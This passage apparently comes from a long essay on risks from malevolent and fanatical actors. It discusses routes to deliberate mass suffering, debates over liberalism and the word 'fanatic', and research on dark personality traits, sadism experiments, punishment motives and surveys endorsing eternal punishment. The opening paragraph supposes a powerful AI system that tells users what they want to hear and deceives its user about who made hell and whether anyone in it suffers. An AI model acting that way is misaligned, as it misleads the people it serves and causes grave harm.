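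In a second route, an AI could create a hell without anyone ordering it. Current AI models sometimes tell users what they want to hear. The essay describes a far more powerful system that changes the world to match its user's beliefs. If the user expected paradise to include a view of the damned, the system might create both and present them as God's work. However, a system that would deceive its user about who made hell could also deceive him about whether anyone in it feels pain, and unfeeling images would please him just as well. The system would need real victims only if its goal were to make the scripture literally true.

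Secular rulers could punish "traitors" or "counterrevolutionaries" similarly, and the argument about usurping God would not sway them. Their ideologies usually lack a doctrine of eternal punishment, but people can want such punishment without being religious. Some atheists and agnostics endorsed it in a six-country survey by Althaus and his co-authors. Secular regimes have also run large systems of torture. The essay argues that their cruelty often went beyond what was needed to deter people or extract confessions, and takes this as a sign of retributive motives. Sadistic guards or careless officials could also explain some of the excess.

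The last route is competition within a movement. Members may try to prove their loyalty by demanding harsher punishments than their rivals do, until anyone who proposes only execution looks like a traitor. They may also keep widening the definition of an enemy so that there is always somebody left to punish. The essay cites the Terror during the French Revolution and Mao's Cultural Revolution. A group could thus adopt a policy that few of its members privately want. But such competition can also be self-defeating. In July 1794, deputies who feared that they would be next turned on Robespierre, and his execution helped bring the Terror to an end. A ruler with complete control would not need to prove his loyalty to anyone, so this competition is more likely to shape a movement's aims while it is still seeking power.

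### Whether liberal ideologies are safer

In a comment on the essay, a sociologist from Indonesia objected that ideologies can be dangerous without any obvious zealots. People may come to see a harmful way of thinking as neutral and rational. The sociologist drew on Max Horkheimer and Theodor Adorno, German philosophers who wrote in response to fascism and argued that reason can shrink into calculation and control, and then serve domination. The main example was Indonesia's anti-communist purges of 1965–66, which killed between 500,000 and 1 million people. The United States supported them while presenting liberal democracy as a model for the world.

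One of the essay's authors replied that the Nazis had rejected Enlightenment values from the start, replacing evidence and debate with racial myth and obedience to a leader. The author argued that their efficient use of railways did not show a commitment to reason. The author agreed that a society can keep its technical skill while losing its capacity for moral reflection, but denied that Enlightenment values cause this. On Indonesia, the author accepted that the United States bore substantial responsibility, but blamed a fanatical anti-communism that divided the world into good and evil and justified any means.

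Other commenters objected that communists can also use their own principles to condemn Stalin, and that if every liberal crime counts as a departure from liberalism, no crime can count against it. The author answered that liberal states commit atrocities by evading their own safeguards. American officials hid Cold War operations from Congress and the public, and the government later declassified records that let people condemn those operations. Lenin's followers, by contrast, concentrated power in one party and suppressed its opponents as a matter of doctrine.

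This is a good argument for courts, elections and a free press, but a weaker one for expecting people with liberal beliefs to behave well. Katsafanas suggests that someone who wholeheartedly holds freedom from coercion sacred could not force it on others without inner conflict. The Cold War shows that governments can tolerate that conflict when they believe freedom is under attack.

The comparison also depends on which harms count. A commenter pointed out that British officials used classical liberal ideas to justify doing little about famines in the empire. The essay excludes the famines in British India, which killed around 25 to 30 million people, from its list of the worst atrocities because nobody intended them. That choice is reasonable in a study of deliberate harm, but it means the list cannot show that liberal societies cause less suffering through indifference.

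### The danger in the word "fanatic"

The word "fanatic" has itself been used in calls for violence. In 1525 Martin Luther called rebellious German peasants and their preachers fanatics and urged people to "smite, slay and stab" them. The war killed about 100,000 peasants. Katsafanas summarises the philosopher Justin Steinberg's argument that in early modern Europe the clergy were often the intolerant ones, while the supposed fanatics who challenged them encouraged toleration. Defenders of American slavery later called abolitionists fanatics.

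Katsafanas replies that people misuse "psychopath" too, and that a loosely used word can still have a precise meaning. His definition does not require a bad cause. He counts John Brown, who killed supporters of slavery and tried to start an armed uprising against it, as a fanatic whose cause was just. The philosopher Quassim Cassam instead reserves the word for people with perverted ideals. On Cassam's definition, anyone who uses the label must first judge the cause, as Luther and the slaveholders did with great confidence.

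Even a precise definition of fanaticism can be abused. Calling a whole population fanatical invites others to treat its members the way fanatics treat their opponents, as enemies to eliminate instead of people to reason with. To guard against this, Althaus and his co-authors warn readers not to regard fanatics as irredeemably evil, note that many can reform, and say that trying to disempower them regardless of the consequences would itself risk conflict. They also propose a universal law against deliberately inflicting extreme, involuntary suffering on any sentient being. Because the law would apply to everyone, nobody would first have to decide who is a fanatic.

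## What personality tests show about dark traits

Psychologists infer dark traits from questionnaires, acquaintances' reports and interviews, which give a rough idea of how common callousness and cruelty are.

### How psychologists measure the traits

Most studies use self-report scales. Respondents rate how much they agree with statements, usually from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and the researcher averages the answers. One statement from a sadism scale is that hurting people would make the respondent very uncomfortable, and disagreeing with it raises the score. Scales for the dark factor, or D, combine such statements with others on different themes. For example, respondents rate whether it is wise to store up information to use against people later, and whether they would take a punch if someone they disliked got two.

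Several studies listed in *What is malevolence?* suggest that people have at least partial insight into their dark traits. This contradicts the earlier view of the psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley, who wrote the first clinical description of psychopathy and thought that psychopaths could not see themselves as others saw them. Callous people may answer fairly honestly when they are anonymous and have nothing to lose, but they have a strong incentive not to when they apply for a powerful job.

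Researchers can also ask people who know the respondent. Malesza and Kaczmarek (2020) had 266 participants at two German universities each collect ratings from three acquaintances. Self-ratings and acquaintances' ratings correlated at 0.46 for callousness, where 1 would be perfect agreement, but at only 0.16 for the exploitative, entitled side of narcissism. Uzieblo and colleagues (2022) studied 259 couples and found that women tended to rate their partners as less psychopathic than the men rated themselves. The women were least accurate about manipulativeness. An outside opinion therefore does not always correct for self-flattery.

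The Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R) depends less on what people admit than self-report questionnaires do. A trained assessor interviews the person, compares the answers with official records, and scores each of 20 items from 0 to 2. In North America, the usual cut-off for psychopathy is 30 points out of 40.

### Impulsive and controlled psychopathy

The PCL-R items fall into two main groups. As Althaus and Baumann describe them, the first covers cruelty, grandiosity, manipulativeness and lack of guilt, and the second covers impulsivity, angry reactions and a lack of realistic goals. The first group has about eight items. Someone who got the maximum score on all eight and zero on everything else would have 16 points, little more than half the cut-off. An assessor could therefore find a person utterly callous and still not classify him as a psychopath.

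Impulsive psychopaths are much easier to find than callous people who plan ahead, the kind Althaus and Baumann worry about most. In a study of British households, Coid and colleagues linked psychopathic traits to imprisonment, psychiatric admission and homelessness, and the link was strongest for impulsive traits. A callous person who plans ahead may avoid all three outcomes.

Nobody knows how many callous people have good self-control, and *What is malevolence?* lists this as a question for future research. They should be a minority of callous people, since callousness and impulsivity tend to go together, but figures for psychopathy as a whole cannot show how small a minority.

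### The dark factor

In 2018 the psychologists Morten Moshagen, Benjamin Hilbig and Ingo Zettler proposed a general factor, D, to explain the correlations among dark traits. It is similar to g, the general factor of intelligence that Charles Spearman proposed early in the twentieth century to explain why people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. They define D as a tendency to pursue one's own benefit at other people's expense, together with beliefs that justify doing so. The benefit can be money, status or pleasure. *Measuring the Dark Core of Personality* (Moshagen, Zettler and Hilbig, 2019) explains how one disposition could take several forms. A person with high D may hardly notice the harm he does, as in psychopathy. He may notice it and not care, as in Machiavellianism, or he may enjoy it, as in sadism.

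To derive D, the three psychologists used 93 questions from scales for nine traits. Besides the dark tetrad, these included egoism, spitefulness and moral disengagement, which is the habit of explaining away one's own wrongdoing. They fitted a model that divides each answer into three parts:

Answer = (a × D) + (b × specific trait) + remainder

The weights a and b differ from question to question. D can affect the answer to every question, whereas the part specific to sadism affects only the sadism questions. The model with a single general factor fitted well, and that factor stayed nearly the same when the researchers used random subsets of the questions. Spearman's g is similarly stable, since any large and varied set of mental tests yields much the same factor.

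About a quarter of the original questions measured D poorly. Only ten were reversed, meaning that agreement lowered the score, so people who agree with almost anything could score too high. Moshagen and colleagues therefore collected answers from more than 165,000 people and reduced a pool of 184 questions on twelve traits to scales of 70, 35 and 16 questions, with about half the questions reversed.

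On the longest scale, D accounted for 85% of the variation that the questions had in common. It accounted for all the shared variation among the psychopathy and Machiavellianism questions, but about a quarter of the shared variation among the sadism questions was specific to sadism. The researchers point out that they chose questions that measured D well, which makes the specific traits look less distinct than they are.

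Even so, enjoyment of cruelty seems to be partly separate from general ruthlessness, and a single D score can hide it. Suppose someone gives the darkest answer, 5, to four questions about hurting people and a 2 to the other twelve on the short scale. His average is 2.75, lower than that of someone who gives the neutral answer, 3, to every question.

### Whether D is more than low agreeableness

Agreeableness is one of the Big Five, the broad traits that psychologists most often use to describe personality. Agreeable people are kind, trusting and cooperative. *Examining the conceptual and empirical distinctiveness of Agreeableness and "dark" personality items* raises the possibility that D is low agreeableness under a new name. Psychologists call this mistake the jangle fallacy. Moshagen, Zettler, Horsten and colleagues (2020) disagreed in *Agreeableness and the common core of dark traits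 are functionally different constructs*. They measured agreeableness in 729 people with five established questionnaires and compared it with D on seven outcomes chosen on theoretical grounds, including actual behaviour.

Part of the dispute is about what agreeableness includes. People can be stubborn and irritable without exploiting anyone, and some fraudsters are pleasant company. HEXACO, a rival to the Big Five, has a sixth trait called Honesty-Humility, which covers sincerity, fairness and modesty. Low scores on it describe such fraudsters better than low agreeableness does. In *Beyond low Agreeableness*, Scholz (2022) proposed that hostile traits fit low agreeableness best when they mainly involve emotion, low Honesty-Humility when they mainly involve behaviour, and D when they mainly involve beliefs.

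Paulhus and Klaiber (2020) object to treating any broad trait such as agreeableness as the core of narrower ones, because the broad trait gets its meaning from them. They also deny that the dark traits have become superfluous. Their objection could also apply to D. Questions whose answers rise and fall together will always yield a general factor, whether or not a single disposition produces the answers. It is therefore safest to treat D as a summary of someone's answers, which is enough for estimating how many people give alarming ones.

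### How common high scores are

Prevalence depends heavily on where researchers put the cut-off. *What is malevolence?* infers from the main figures it gathers that psychopathy and narcissistic personality disorder each affect at least about 2% of people. The psychopathy figures in the table come from a meta-analysis by Sanz-García and colleagues (2021), which pooled earlier studies. Those for narcissistic personality disorder come from Trull and colleagues (2010), who studied American adults, and from a worldwide meta-analysis by Winsper and colleagues (2020). The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

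| Trait or answer | People studied | Rule for counting someone | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychopathy, all instruments | 11,497 adults in Western countries | Each instrument's own cut-off | 4.5% (1.6–7.9%) |
| Psychopathy, PCL-R only | Part of the same group | PCL-R cut-off | 1.2% (0–3.7%) |
| Narcissistic personality disorder | 43,093 US adults | Five of nine symptoms, at least one of them causing problems in social life or work | 6.2% |
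| The same, strict rule | The same adults | Five of nine symptoms, all of them causing distress or impairment | 1.0% |
| The same, worldwide | Pooled studies | Varies by study | 1.9% (0.1–5.6%) |
| High D | Over 2 million people who took the test online | Average answer of at least 4 out of 5 | About 3% |
| Would like to make some people suffer, even at the cost of going to hell with them | Over 37,000 people in more than 30 countries | Agrees or strongly agrees | 16.7% |

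The figure of 2% is a reasonable middle estimate but not a firm minimum, since the PCL-R gives 1.2% and all the confidence intervals extend below 2%. The strict rule for narcissism also leaves out people these writers have most reason to fear, because it does not count narcissists whose grandiosity never troubles them or interferes with their careers.

Agreement with the statement may reflect vengefulness or a belief in deserved punishment more than enjoyment, so the 16.7% figure does not mean that one person in six is a sadist. A father might agree while thinking of the man who abused his child, and many people presumably do not take the part about hell literally. In the same data, about 12% showed indifference by disagreeing that hurting people would make them very uncomfortable. Revenge is also a fairly common motive outside the dark-trait literature. In 2021, over 12% of respondents to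 the Socio-Economic Panel, a long-running German household survey, agreed that they take revenge for a serious wrong.

Some respondents are careless or joking. *What is malevolence?* considers how the results would change if about 4% were insincere. If that 4% chose random answers to the question about making people suffer, two-fifths of them would have agreed by chance, and 15.7% of the other respondents would have agreed. If all of the 4% agreed as a joke, the figure for the other respondents would still be 13.2%.

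Joke answers could distort the 3% figure for high D much more. If 2% of test-takers chose the darkest answer every time for fun, they would make up two-thirds of the high scorers. Random clicking is less of a problem, because it rarely produces an average of 4 over 16 questions. Someone who agreed with every statement would average only 3, since half the statements are reversed. In their own studies, Moshagen and colleagues excluded people who failed attention checks, took less than two seconds per question or always chose the same option.

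Self-selection is harder to correct. Many visitors found the dark factor website through news coverage and took the test to learn their own scores. If high scorers were three times as likely as other people to take the test, a 3% share among visitors would mean about 1% in the population. If they were a third as likely, the population share would be more than 8%. Nobody knows which is closer, and people who understate their dark traits lower all these figures.

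The claim that enough people have highly elevated dark traits to be a concern depends more on how bad high scorers are than on their exact share of the population, since even 1% of the world's adults is tens of millions of people. Someone can reach an average of 4 by mildly agreeing with every dark statement. By the standard of *What is malevolence?*, such answers would be worrying in anyone with significant influence over transformative AI, but most people who give them will never commit cruelty comparable to Stalin's or Mao's.

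### Stability, genes and sex differences

Scores on D change little over short periods. When 77 people took the 70-question scale twice, about five weeks apart, their two scores correlated at 0.95. Moshagen and colleagues also cite a study in which people's rank on D changed little over four years, and D often predicted a person's later score on a dark trait about as well as their earlier score on that trait did. This is some evidence that D is more than a summary of the dark traits, though people answered similar questionnaires both times.

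Genes contribute to these differences. Vernon and colleagues (2008), whom Althaus and Baumann cite, compared identical with non-identical twins and estimated heritability at roughly 60% for narcissism and psychopathy and 30% for Machiavellianism. Heritability is the share of the differences within a population that is due to genetic differences. A heritability of 60% does not mean that genes fix 60% of any one person's character, and the figure would change if people's upbringings became more or less alike.

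Heritable traits can also respond to treatment. Da Silva and colleagues (2021) tried a compassion-based therapy with boys in youth detention and found that it reduced psychopathic traits more than standard treatment did. Their sample was small, however, and Harris and Rice (2006) were pessimistic after reviewing earlier attempts to treat psychopathy.

Men score somewhat higher than women on the dark triad, according to a meta-analysis by Muris and colleagues (2017). A modest difference in averages can become a large one at the extremes. Suppose scores follow a bell curve and the male average is half a standard deviation higher. A cut-off two standard deviations above the female average would then pick out about 2.3% of women and 6.7% of men. A sample with too many men will therefore overstate how common high scores are. Men made up 64% of the first sample that Moshagen and colleagues used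 to choose their questions.

### Social conditions

Average scores also differ between societies. In 2025, Zettler, Moshagen and colleagues reported that D, measured in about 1.8 million people across 183 countries, was higher where corruption, inequality, poverty and violence had been worse some twenty years earlier. They found a similar pattern among US states. Because the bad conditions came first, high scorers in the later sample cannot simply have created them. But a third factor, such as a long history of weak government, might explain both the conditions and the scores.

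Higher scores in corrupt countries may also reflect realistic caution. In the 2019 research, D correlated at 0.92 with the belief that the world is a ruthless struggle for power and resources, and at only −0.31 with empathy. Moshagen and colleagues think high scorers use this belief to justify exploiting people. But where officials demand bribes and courts can't be trusted, someone who doesn't want to hurt anyone might sensibly keep damaging information about others to protect himself. Comparing countries is also harder because many participants answered in English although it was not their first language, and the researchers did not formally test whether the questions work equally well in every country.

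If bad conditions make people more callous, corruption and violence could increase both the number of malevolent people and their chances of gaining power. Reducing corruption would then help in both ways, without anyone having to identify the dangerous individuals.

### Overlapping and mislabelled scales

Joshua Miller and colleagues published the best-known critique of dark triad research in 2019. They objected that researchers too often rely on self-report alone and on convenient samples, such as students and online volunteers. They also criticised giving each trait a single score. A bold, domineering person and an insecure, envious one, for example, may get the same narcissism score.

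Researchers often try to remove the overlap among the traits statistically. For example, they might report how psychopathy relates to violence after subtracting what it shares with narcissism and Machiavellianism. Miller and colleagues argue that the results are difficult to interpret. Much of what the three traits share is callousness, and it is hard to say what a psychopath without callousness would be like.

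Some labels are misleading too. *What is malevolence?* notes that the question about feeling uncomfortable when hurting people is labelled as sadism, although it measures a lack of concern about hurting people rather than pleasure in it. The question about making people suffer comes from a scale for amorality caused by frustration. A researcher who trusted the labels would count indifferent people as sadists and miss some people who want others to suffer.

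Machiavellianism may be the most seriously mislabelled trait. In theory, Machiavellians differ from psychopaths in being patient and strategic. But Mach-IV, the most established Machiavellianism scale, does not measure planning, and Miller and colleagues found that existing scales barely distinguish Machiavellianism from psychopathy. Studies of "Machiavellians" may therefore be describing ordinary psychopathy, including its impulsiveness. The careful, ruthless planner whom Althaus and Baumann fear would have no distinctive score on these scales, even if he answered the questions honestly.

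## Laboratory experiments on cruelty and punishment

When a questionnaire asks people whether they enjoy hurting others, some may say yes as a joke and others may falsely deny it. Experimenters can check these answers by giving people a chance to do harm and recording what they choose. For ethical reasons, the harm has to be mild or faked. The better designs also rule out all but one motive for causing it.

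### Killing bugs

In *Behavioral Confirmation of Everyday Sadism* (2013), Buckels, Jones and Paulhus told 71 psychology students that the study was about tolerance for difficult jobs. Each student chose one of four tasks: killing bugs, helping the experimenter kill them, cleaning dirty toilets, or enduring pain from ice water. Students who chose to kill bugs had to drop live woodlice named Muffin, Ike and Tootsie into a coffee grinder that made a crunching sound. A hidden barrier kept the animals away from the blades.

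Every option was unpleasant because almost everyone would have chosen a pleasant one. The option of cleaning toilets also helped to rule out the explanation that sadists are simply hard to disgust, since they should then have been as willing to clean toilets as to kill bugs.

Nineteen students chose to kill, 19 chose to assist, 24 chose the toilets and nine chose the ice water. Students who scored higher on a sadism scale were more likely to choose killing. A rise of one standard deviation in the score roughly doubled the odds, which would raise a 27% chance of choosing to kill to about 43%. But the estimate is very imprecise. For one extra point on the scale, the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio ran from 1.09, almost no effect, to 10.76, a very large one. The result was no longer statistically significant when the researchers left gender and fear of bugs out of the analysis.

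High scorers who killed bugs also reported more pleasure afterwards than high scorers who chose other tasks. Because the students picked their own tasks, this doesn't show that killing caused the pleasure. Part of the gap arose because high scorers who chose other tasks reported especially little pleasure.

Far fewer people harm bugs when doing nothing is an option. The British Psychological Society describes an experiment in which 129 people watched either a dull film of a waterfall or a documentary about the Alps, with a grinder and three maggots that had been given names beside them. They could shred the maggots, but only 13 did. Twelve of those 13 were watching the waterfall, which suggests that boredom matters as well as character.

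Later experiments suggest that pleasure in cruelty is linked to coldheartedness, the part of psychopathy that involves a lack of feeling for others. Lobbestael, van Teffelen and Baumeister (2019), in *Psychopathy subfactors distinctively predispose to dispositional and state-level of sadistic pleasure*, found that coldhearted men felt better and less guilty after apparently grinding bugs. They acknowledged suggesting to the 120 participants that they put at least some bugs in the grinder, so some men may have been obeying. Lobbestael, Wolf and colleagues (2024), in *Those who (enjoy to) hurt*, gave another 120 people a bug task and a noise task, and measured their pleasure before and after each. According to PsyPost's *New psychology study shows how a dark trait predicts a disturbing kind of pleasure*, 11% reported more pleasure after grinding bugs and 20% after blasting a person with noise.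 Coldhearted people enjoyed the grinding more but did not grind more bugs.

Enjoying harm and being willing to do it are therefore partly separate. *Disentangling Counter-Empathy* similarly reports that, when people read descriptions of emotional harm, their scores for everyday sadism correlated at 0.37 with willingness to inflict it but at only 0.13 with positive feelings about it. Enjoyment may also grow with practice. The review *Sadism and Personality Disorders* describes an experiment in which researchers told people to begin by grinding either one bug or five, and those who began with five had a more favourable change in mood.

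### Noise blasts at an innocent opponent

For their other experiment, Buckels and colleagues had 71 students play a reaction game against a fictitious opponent, supposedly in another room. Before each round, both players chose how loud a blast of noise the loser would hear, from 0 to 10. The winner could deliver the blast for up to five seconds. The opponent always chose 0, so the student had nothing to avenge and no attack to prevent.

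Some students could deliver the blast at once, while the others first had to count how often a certain letter appeared in two or three paragraphs of nonsense text. The chore was meant to distinguish sadists, who want to cause pain, from callous people, who don't mind causing it but have little reason to do boring work to hurt a stranger. The table shows how strongly each trait correlated with the students' behaviour, after adjustment for gender.

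| Trait | Strength of free blasts | Times the student worked to deliver a blast |
|---|---|---|
| Sadism | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| Psychopathy | 0.62 | 0.22 |
| Narcissism | 0.39 | −0.04 |
| Machiavellianism | 0.12 | 0.04 |

The pattern is what the theory predicts, but Buckels and colleagues go too far in concluding that only sadists were willing to work to hurt someone. The group that had to work included at most 39 students, few enough that chance could easily produce a gap between 0.40 and 0.22. When the researchers adjusted for the other dark traits, the link between sadism and working to hurt was marginally significant (p = 0.08). Such adjustments are doubtful if Blötner and Mokros (2023), in *The next distinction without a difference*, are right that psychopathy and sadism scales measure much the same thing.

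### Whether the victim has to suffer

Larger studies support the main finding. *Sadism and Aggressive Behavior* (Chester, DeWall and Enjaian, 2019) reports eight studies with 2,255 people in total. Besides noise blasts, the studies had participants choose how much hot sauce someone who hated spicy food had to eat. Sadism predicted harm to innocent people as well as to people who had provoked the participant, even after adjustment for impulsivity and other dark traits. Participants who scored higher on sadism also reported more pleasure while harming others.

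One of these studies tested whether sadists want their victims to suffer or just enjoy being aggressive. Chester explained in an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology that the researchers told half the participants their noise had given the other person a painful migraine, and the other half that it had been slightly annoying. High scorers on sadism enjoyed themselves more than other participants only when they believed they had caused a migraine. When they thought the noise had done no real harm, they enjoyed it less than others did.

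This is the best experimental evidence that some people value suffering itself, which makes deliberate suffering so hard to prevent through bargaining. However, nobody actually had a migraine. The belief that someone did was enough, so a convincing fake might satisfy such a person. Chester suggests that showing sadists that their victims are unharmed could spoil their pleasure, but adds that this needs testing before anyone uses it as a treatment.

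The pleasure did not last, and soon after the act high scorers reported more sadness and anger. Chester compares this to a hangover and suspects it may lead them to look for another victim, but the studies did not follow participants long enough to test this. The change in mood may also depend on the activity. *Are everyday sadists specifically attracted to violent video games* reports that people with higher sadism scores were in a less negative mood after playing a violent game.

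The link between sadism and aggression does not appear in every experiment. In *Articulating the Heart of Darkness*, a dissertation that Chester supervised, Lasko (2021) had 220 students play an online game against invented opponents. On each turn they could earn points, protect their own or take an opponent's. None of four sadism measures predicted how often they took points, although self-centred and antisocial traits did. Most students didn't think they had hurt anyone, and their average rating of the victims' suffering was 2.1 on a scale from 1 to 7. That fits the migraine result, since a sadist would gain little from taking points if the victims didn't seem to suffer. This explanation is after the fact, though, and the negative result may simply be correct.

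In these studies, a "high" scorer is often someone one standard deviation above the average, and about one student in six scores at least that high. Very few of these students would torture anyone. Some people who send a loud noise to a stranger they cannot see would be horrified to hear a scream, and a careful sadist might behave well in front of an experimenter. The experiments therefore support using the questionnaires as a rough guide to behaviour, but they cannot show how many people would commit serious cruelty if they had the power.

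### Separating desert from deterrence

Experiments on punishment face a different difficulty, because the same prison sentence can both make an offender suffer and discourage future crimes. In *Why Do We Punish?*, Carlsmith, Darley and Robinson (2002) separated these aims by varying details of a crime that should each matter to only one of them.

Someone who punishes offenders according to what they deserve should care about motive. An embezzler who pays for a lavish life deserves more punishment than one who takes the same sum to help his company's underpaid workers abroad. To deter crime, a punisher should consider the chance of getting caught and set higher fines when that chance is low, even though offenders don't deserve more punishment for being harder to catch. If a fraud brings in $10,000 and half of all fraudsters are caught, a fine must exceed $20,000 to make the crime unprofitable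 on average. If only a tenth are caught, it must exceed $100,000.

In a study of 336 people, Carlsmith and colleagues found that sentences depended on the seriousness of the crime and hardly at all on how common it was or how often offenders were caught. In another study, 351 people expressed strong support for deterrence but still chose sentences according to what the offender deserved. *Incapacitation and Just Deserts as Motives for Punishment* (Darley, Carlsmith and Robinson, 2000) reports two experiments in which an offender's likelihood of reoffending did not affect the sentences people gave. *On Justifying Punishment* (Carlsmith, 2008) reports that people in nationally representative samples supported deterrence-based laws in the abstract but rejected their consequences.

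These participants judged written descriptions of crimes. They may also have ignored the chance of detection only because they didn't calculate how it affects deterrence, which few people would think to do unprompted.

### Punishment the offender never learns about

Crockett, Özdemir and Fehr (2014), in *The Value of Vengeance and the Demand for Deterrence*, avoided both problems by using real money and a punishment that could not deter. Their 111 punishers, all men, each played 54 games with different strangers in Zurich. In each game, the punisher and a bystander could each entrust 5 Swiss francs to a third player, the trustee. The experimenters multiplied the money by a number from 2 to 6, and the trustee returned none, a quarter or half of it. With a multiplier of 4, for example, the trustee received 20 francs for the punisher's 5 and could send back 0, 5 or 10. The punisher then received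 another 5 francs and could spend any of it to reduce the trustee's earnings by twice the amount spent.

In the open version, the trustee received a letter telling him about the punishment, but in the hidden version he never found out. He did not know the multiplier or what a computer had returned to the other player on his behalf, so he could not infer the punishment from his final payment. The punishers had to pass a quiz showing that they understood this, so they could not have chosen a hidden punishment to teach him a lesson.

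Punishers still spent more on hidden punishment when the trustee had cheated them than when he had been fair (d = 0.74, where 0.5 counts as a medium effect). They also punished trustees who had cheated the bystander, though the effect on spending was smaller and not quite statistically significant (d = 0.47).

Envy or spite might also lead someone to take money from a richer player, so the experimenters included games in which the computer decided how much the trustee returned. Punishers spent less in these games (d = 0.63 when they had lost out themselves), so blame mattered as well as the difference in earnings. Bone and Raihani, in *Human punishment is motivated by both a desire for revenge and a desire for equality*, likewise argue that both motives play a part.

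The men punished more heavily when punishment was open than when it was hidden, and Crockett and colleagues attribute this to a wish to communicate the norm. But someone who wants revenge may also want the offender to know about it. If so, what these men paid for hidden punishment is the least they would pay for retribution.

When asked about their motives, the punishers rated retribution at 1.75 out of 5 and deterrence at 3.06. Their ratings for retribution did not correlate with their hidden punishments. Surveys of people's reasons for punishing may therefore miss much of the retributive motive.

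Moral punishers do not need to see their victims as less than human. *Dehumanization increases instrumental violence, but not moral violence* (Rai, Valdesolo and Graham, 2017) found that dehumanising victims made people more willing to harm them for gain but not for moral reasons. Another team replicated the study in 2024. Reminding punishers that an offender is human may therefore do little to restrain them.

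### Punishing people who cooperate

Some people pay to harm others who have treated them well. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) had 1,120 people in 16 cities play a game in groups of four. Each round, players received 20 tokens each, which they could keep or put into a common project. Every token put into the project paid 0.4 tokens to each of the four players, so the group received 1.6 tokens in total, but the giver lost 0.6 overall. Players then saw what the others had given and could spend one token to make another player lose three.

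Taking tokens from a player who gave less than you may express anger at a free rider or encourage him to give more, but neither reason applies to a player who gave as much as you or more. Punishing such players was rare in Boston and Nottingham but common in Athens and Muscat. In some cities, it was heavy enough to cancel the rise in cooperation that punishment usually brings. It was more common in countries where the rule of law was weak and people were more tolerant of tax evasion and similar cheating. D scores are likewise higher in more corrupt societies.

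The design rules out the possibility that players were punished because they deserved it in the ordinary sense, but it leaves several other motives. Players could not see who had punished them, and some may have retaliated against generous players whom they suspected. Others may have wanted to finish ahead or disliked looking bad by comparison. None of these motives requires enjoying another person's pain, and the victims lost only tokens. Still, the variation between cities suggests that willingness to harm the innocent depends partly on social conditions.

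### Whether a sense of proportion limits punishment

The finding that people match punishment to the seriousness of the crime is partly reassuring. Carlsmith and colleagues cite research showing that people largely agree on which crimes are worse. A ruler who tortured pickpockets would offend most people's sense of justice, so he could not rely on ordinary retributive feeling for support.

But the experiments measured how sentences rise with the seriousness of the crime, not their upper limit. Proportionality in retributive theory has the same problem, since people can rank crimes sensibly and still punish all of them far too harshly.

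These experiments limited how severely participants could punish, so nobody could have shown a desire for limitless punishment. Crockett's punishers could take at most 10 francs, and the loudest noise lasted five seconds. Averages would also hide a small minority with this desire. If 1% of people had it, a sample of 336 would contain about three of them.

Punishment meant to deter becomes pointless once there is nobody left to deter, but retribution does not depend on results. Crockett and colleagues warn that people who find retribution satisfying may continue it after its benefits have faded. Carlsmith and colleagues cite a 1983 study in which people who said they supported the death penalty as a deterrent still supported it after seeing evidence that it does not deter. A ruler who had defeated every rival would have little left to deter, but he might still think that his enemies deserved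 to suffer.

Punishment also depends on who imposes it. Crockett's participants spent more to punish a trustee who had cheated them than one who had cheated a stranger. In *Third-Party Punishment* (2014), groups of uninvolved people punished more when the penalty could deter than when it could only serve as retribution. Courts make use of such differences by leaving sentencing to people the crime did not affect, whereas a dictator who sentences his own enemies is judging offenses against himself.

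## Surveys of support for eternal punishment and ideological violence

Survey researchers can ask people directly whether they want punishment without end, which laboratory experiments could not reveal, and they can question enough people to detect a view that only a few per cent hold. The drawback is that respondents can endorse eternal torture in two seconds without giving anything up.

### The six-country survey

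*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* reports the fullest survey of support for eternal punishment and ideological violence, with 3,082 respondents from the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Turkey, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, all adults. The analysis includes 1,084 of them.

Respondents rated three statements from 1 to 7. One was that if hell did not exist, "we should create it" to punish all evil people with extreme suffering forever. Another was that the world should have a system that makes people who deserve it feel unbearable pain forever. The third was that the respondent would create such a system if they could.

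People often agree with a statement without thinking about it, so the researchers concentrated on respondents they call "consistent and concerning". To count, a respondent had to do three things:

- agree with the statement, by choosing 5 or higher
- choose "Forever" when asked how long the most evil people should feel unbearable pain, from 11 options that began with "Not at all"
- say that at least 1% of all the people in the world deserve unbearable pain forever

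| Statement | US, UK and Pakistan | China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey |
|---|---|---|
| We should create hell | 11–14% | 19–25% |
| The world should have a system of endless pain | 8–11% | 19–24% |
| I would create such a system | 7–11% | 16–23% |

More than half of all respondents answered 1% or higher, and a quarter answered 7% or higher. One per cent of humanity is about 80 million people, far more than history's worst tyrants and their helpers. Answers of 1% may mean little, because if the slider moved in whole percentages, someone thinking of a few thousand war criminals had to choose between 0% and 1%. Answers of 7% are harder to explain this way, because 7% of humanity is more than half a billion people.

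Religion does not explain the differences between countries. China, where most people are atheist or agnostic, is in the higher group, while Pakistan, where most people are Muslim, is in the lower one. Eriksson and colleagues (2017) studied how people judge those who punish their peers, and found fairly negative judgements in three Western countries and Japan, and more neutral ones in Pakistan, the United Arab Emirates, Russia and China. This fits the high figure for China but not the low one for Pakistan. The comparison is also limited because rebuking a peer is much milder than torturing someone forever.

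Support for creating hell correlated at 0.25 with sadism. The sadism scale has no items about anyone deserving to suffer, so similar wording does not explain the link. Support also correlated with agreement with statements chosen to reflect fanaticism, at 0.26 to 0.37. The highest correlation was with the view that society should make sure the respondent's core beliefs are always followed, whether or not other people agree. The correlation with the belief that some sources of knowledge are always right and should never be doubted was 0.32.

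These links are real but modest. A correlation of 0.25 means differences in sadism account for only about 6% of the differences in support for hell. Some people also tend to agree with whatever they read, which would raise every correlation between statements of this kind. The essay also points out that the wish for eternal punishment could be called fanatical by definition, which would make some link with fanaticism unsurprising.

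### How the filters change the answer

The researchers excluded nearly two-thirds of their respondents. To be included, people had to pass two attention checks, report answering with complete honesty and give a plausible age. The researchers also asked, on different pages, what share of humanity deserves an extremely happy life and what share deserves unbearable pain forever. They excluded anyone whose two answers added up to more than 110%, which allowed ten points for arithmetic errors.

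Before these exclusions, a quarter of Chinese respondents said that at least 58% of humanity deserves eternal pain. After the exclusions, the corresponding figure was 10%.

Pakistan had the least reliable sample, and only 13% of its respondents met the criteria. The table applies the percentages from *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* to 1,000 Pakistani recruits, step by step.

| Step | People left | Share of those who met the criteria |
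|---|---|---|
| Started the survey | 1,000 | – |
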